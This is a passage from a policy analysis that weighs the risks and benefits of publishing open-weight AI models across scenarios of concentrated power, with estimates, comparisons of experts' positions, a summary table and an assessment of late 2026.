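Most substitutes for a release depend on the same government that runs the project. Suppose the release alone would cut the yearly chance of a seizure by 0.05 points, but good audits and oversight would achieve 80% of that reduction without it. The release then adds only 0.01 points, and its benefit equals its harm to safety. If a plotter has a 50% chance of cancelling the audits and oversight first, their expected share of the reduction falls to 40%. The release then adds 0.03 points, worth 300,000 lives, which is three times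 the harm to safety.

This scenario therefore favors publishing early, before the project pulls ahead. The July signatories would agree and would probably also oppose the merger. Greenblatt would agree for models below his AI research threshold, but a government might not start such a project until companies had passed that threshold. Amodei would still want safety tests, but his proposal would work badly here because the government would be testing its own model and judging its competitors'.

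The verdict would reverse if other institutions could actually stop the project's leaders. Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, ideally with allied countries involved, and favours partnerships with companies over nationalisation. It also recommends checks among the project's senior officials so that none can act alone. If several of these bodies had a veto that the president could not remove, a permanent public copy would add much less protection.

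### An authoritarian state near or at the front

The effect of a release here depends on what the state lacks. If it has plenty of chips but a weaker model, a foreign company that publishes a better one immediately strengthens the state's army and police. Suppose this raises the chance of a seizure by 0.02 points. The release then causes 200,000 expected deaths in addition to the 100,000 from misuse, so the risks of seizure and misuse both favour a limit.

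If the state already has an equally good model, it gains almost nothing from the release. Its citizens gain some independence, as do smaller countries that would otherwise have to rent AI from the state. If many smaller countries were in that position, this could reverse the conclusion.

Amodei would rely on chip controls, limits on distillation and safety tests. He thinks China cannot build more powerful models than America without American chips, and that distillation can bring it within a few months of the best American models but not past them (Anthropic). If he is right, a Chinese company's open release has little effect on whether China becomes dominant, and governments should judge the release mainly by its safety risks.

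The July signatories would publish American models because they think early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Greenblatt would apply his usual threshold and also object to a release that revealed important new training methods to a competitor.

Limits work best in this case if the state accepts them too. Lifland wants an international slowdown, but if China rejected it and was determined to race, he would have America continue as slowly as it could without losing. There has been a little cooperation so far. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

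### A leader that publishes its best model

A leader that published its best model would give up most of its exclusive access. Outsiders would lack only its chips and whatever it had not yet released. The release would also add more safety risk than any follower's, because nobody could previously have downloaded a model as capable.

If progress is slow, the benefit of publishing the model probably outweighs the harm to safety. Suppose publication cuts the yearly chance of a seizure of power from 0.1% to 0.04%. This is worth 600,000 lives, six times the harm to safety. If progress is fast and the model can do AI research, the figures are similar to those for publishing the leader's model when one company is far ahead, so a limit is justified.

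No company has recently done this with a language model. Raschka finds that several flagship open models were two to six months behind the frontier at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, and Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to run the model and its agents at scale. But according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, a British government test found its hacking abilities far behind the frontier. Near-frontier performance in some abilities with a lag in dangerous ones is probably the best combination for open release.

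A company has little commercial reason to stay in this position. Publishing can help a follower take customers from the leader, but a leader that publishes gives away what its customers pay for. In July, Mark Zuckerberg warned in the Financial Times about AI becoming concentrated in a few hands (Il Foglio), yet even he had just kept Meta's Muse Spark closed.

The July signatories would welcome such a leader. Amodei would insist on testing the model first, and Greenblatt would accept the release unless the model could significantly speed up AI research. The verdict for the slow-progress case would reverse if the company secretly kept a better model, because it would then get credit for openness while keeping the abilities that matter most in a coup.

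### Which case late 2026 most resembles

The verdicts below apply to a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Case | Effect of release on concentration | Safety cost | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, many developers | Small reduction | Mostly misuse | Limit | An equally dangerous model is already public |
| Slow progress, a few companies far ahead | Large and lasting reduction | Mostly misuse | Publish, narrowly | The government can restrain the leaders |
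| Fast progress, several close rivals | Small, brief reduction | High, because outsiders can also speed up AI research | Limit | The rivals all answer to one government |
| Fast progress, one company far ahead | Almost none from a follower, large from the leader | Misuse from a follower, extreme from the leader | Limit, and share the leader's model with a few independent organisations | The leader shares with nobody, and release adds little risk of extinction |
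| Single government project | Moderate reduction if early, little later | Mostly misuse | Publish before the project pulls ahead | Independent bodies can veto the project's decisions |
| Authoritarian state near or at the front | Increase if the state has chips but a weaker model | Misuse and a stronger authoritarian state | Limit | The state already has an equal model and others depend on it |
| Leader publishes its best model | Largest reduction | Largest, since nothing as capable was public | Publish if progress is slow, limit if it is fast | The leader keeps a better model for itself |

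Late 2026 looks most like the scenario of fast progress with several close rivals. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In November, he added that AI could not yet build its successors entirely without people but might soon.

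There may be fewer close rivals than the case assumes. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argued in September that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Both are subject to the same government, which showed in June that it could cut off a model within hours. The situation therefore partly resembles a single government project. Because Chinese developers are only months behind, it also overlaps with the case of an authoritarian state near the frontier.

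The match is far from certain. A doubling is well short of the fivefold speed-up in the example, and it might be specific to Anthropic. Public scores show that no company is far ahead with the models it sells, but they don't cover unreleased ones. A reasonable guess is a 60% chance that fast progress with close rivals is the best description, and perhaps a 15% chance that one company is already far ahead in private. Most of the remaining 25% or so is the chance that the acceleration fades.

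If the match is right, a limit is most clearly justified for the next models that can speed up AI research, which might be available to download in 2027. A limit would do much less about hacking abilities that are already public. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers would still have GLM-5.3 even if another model of the same ability were blocked.
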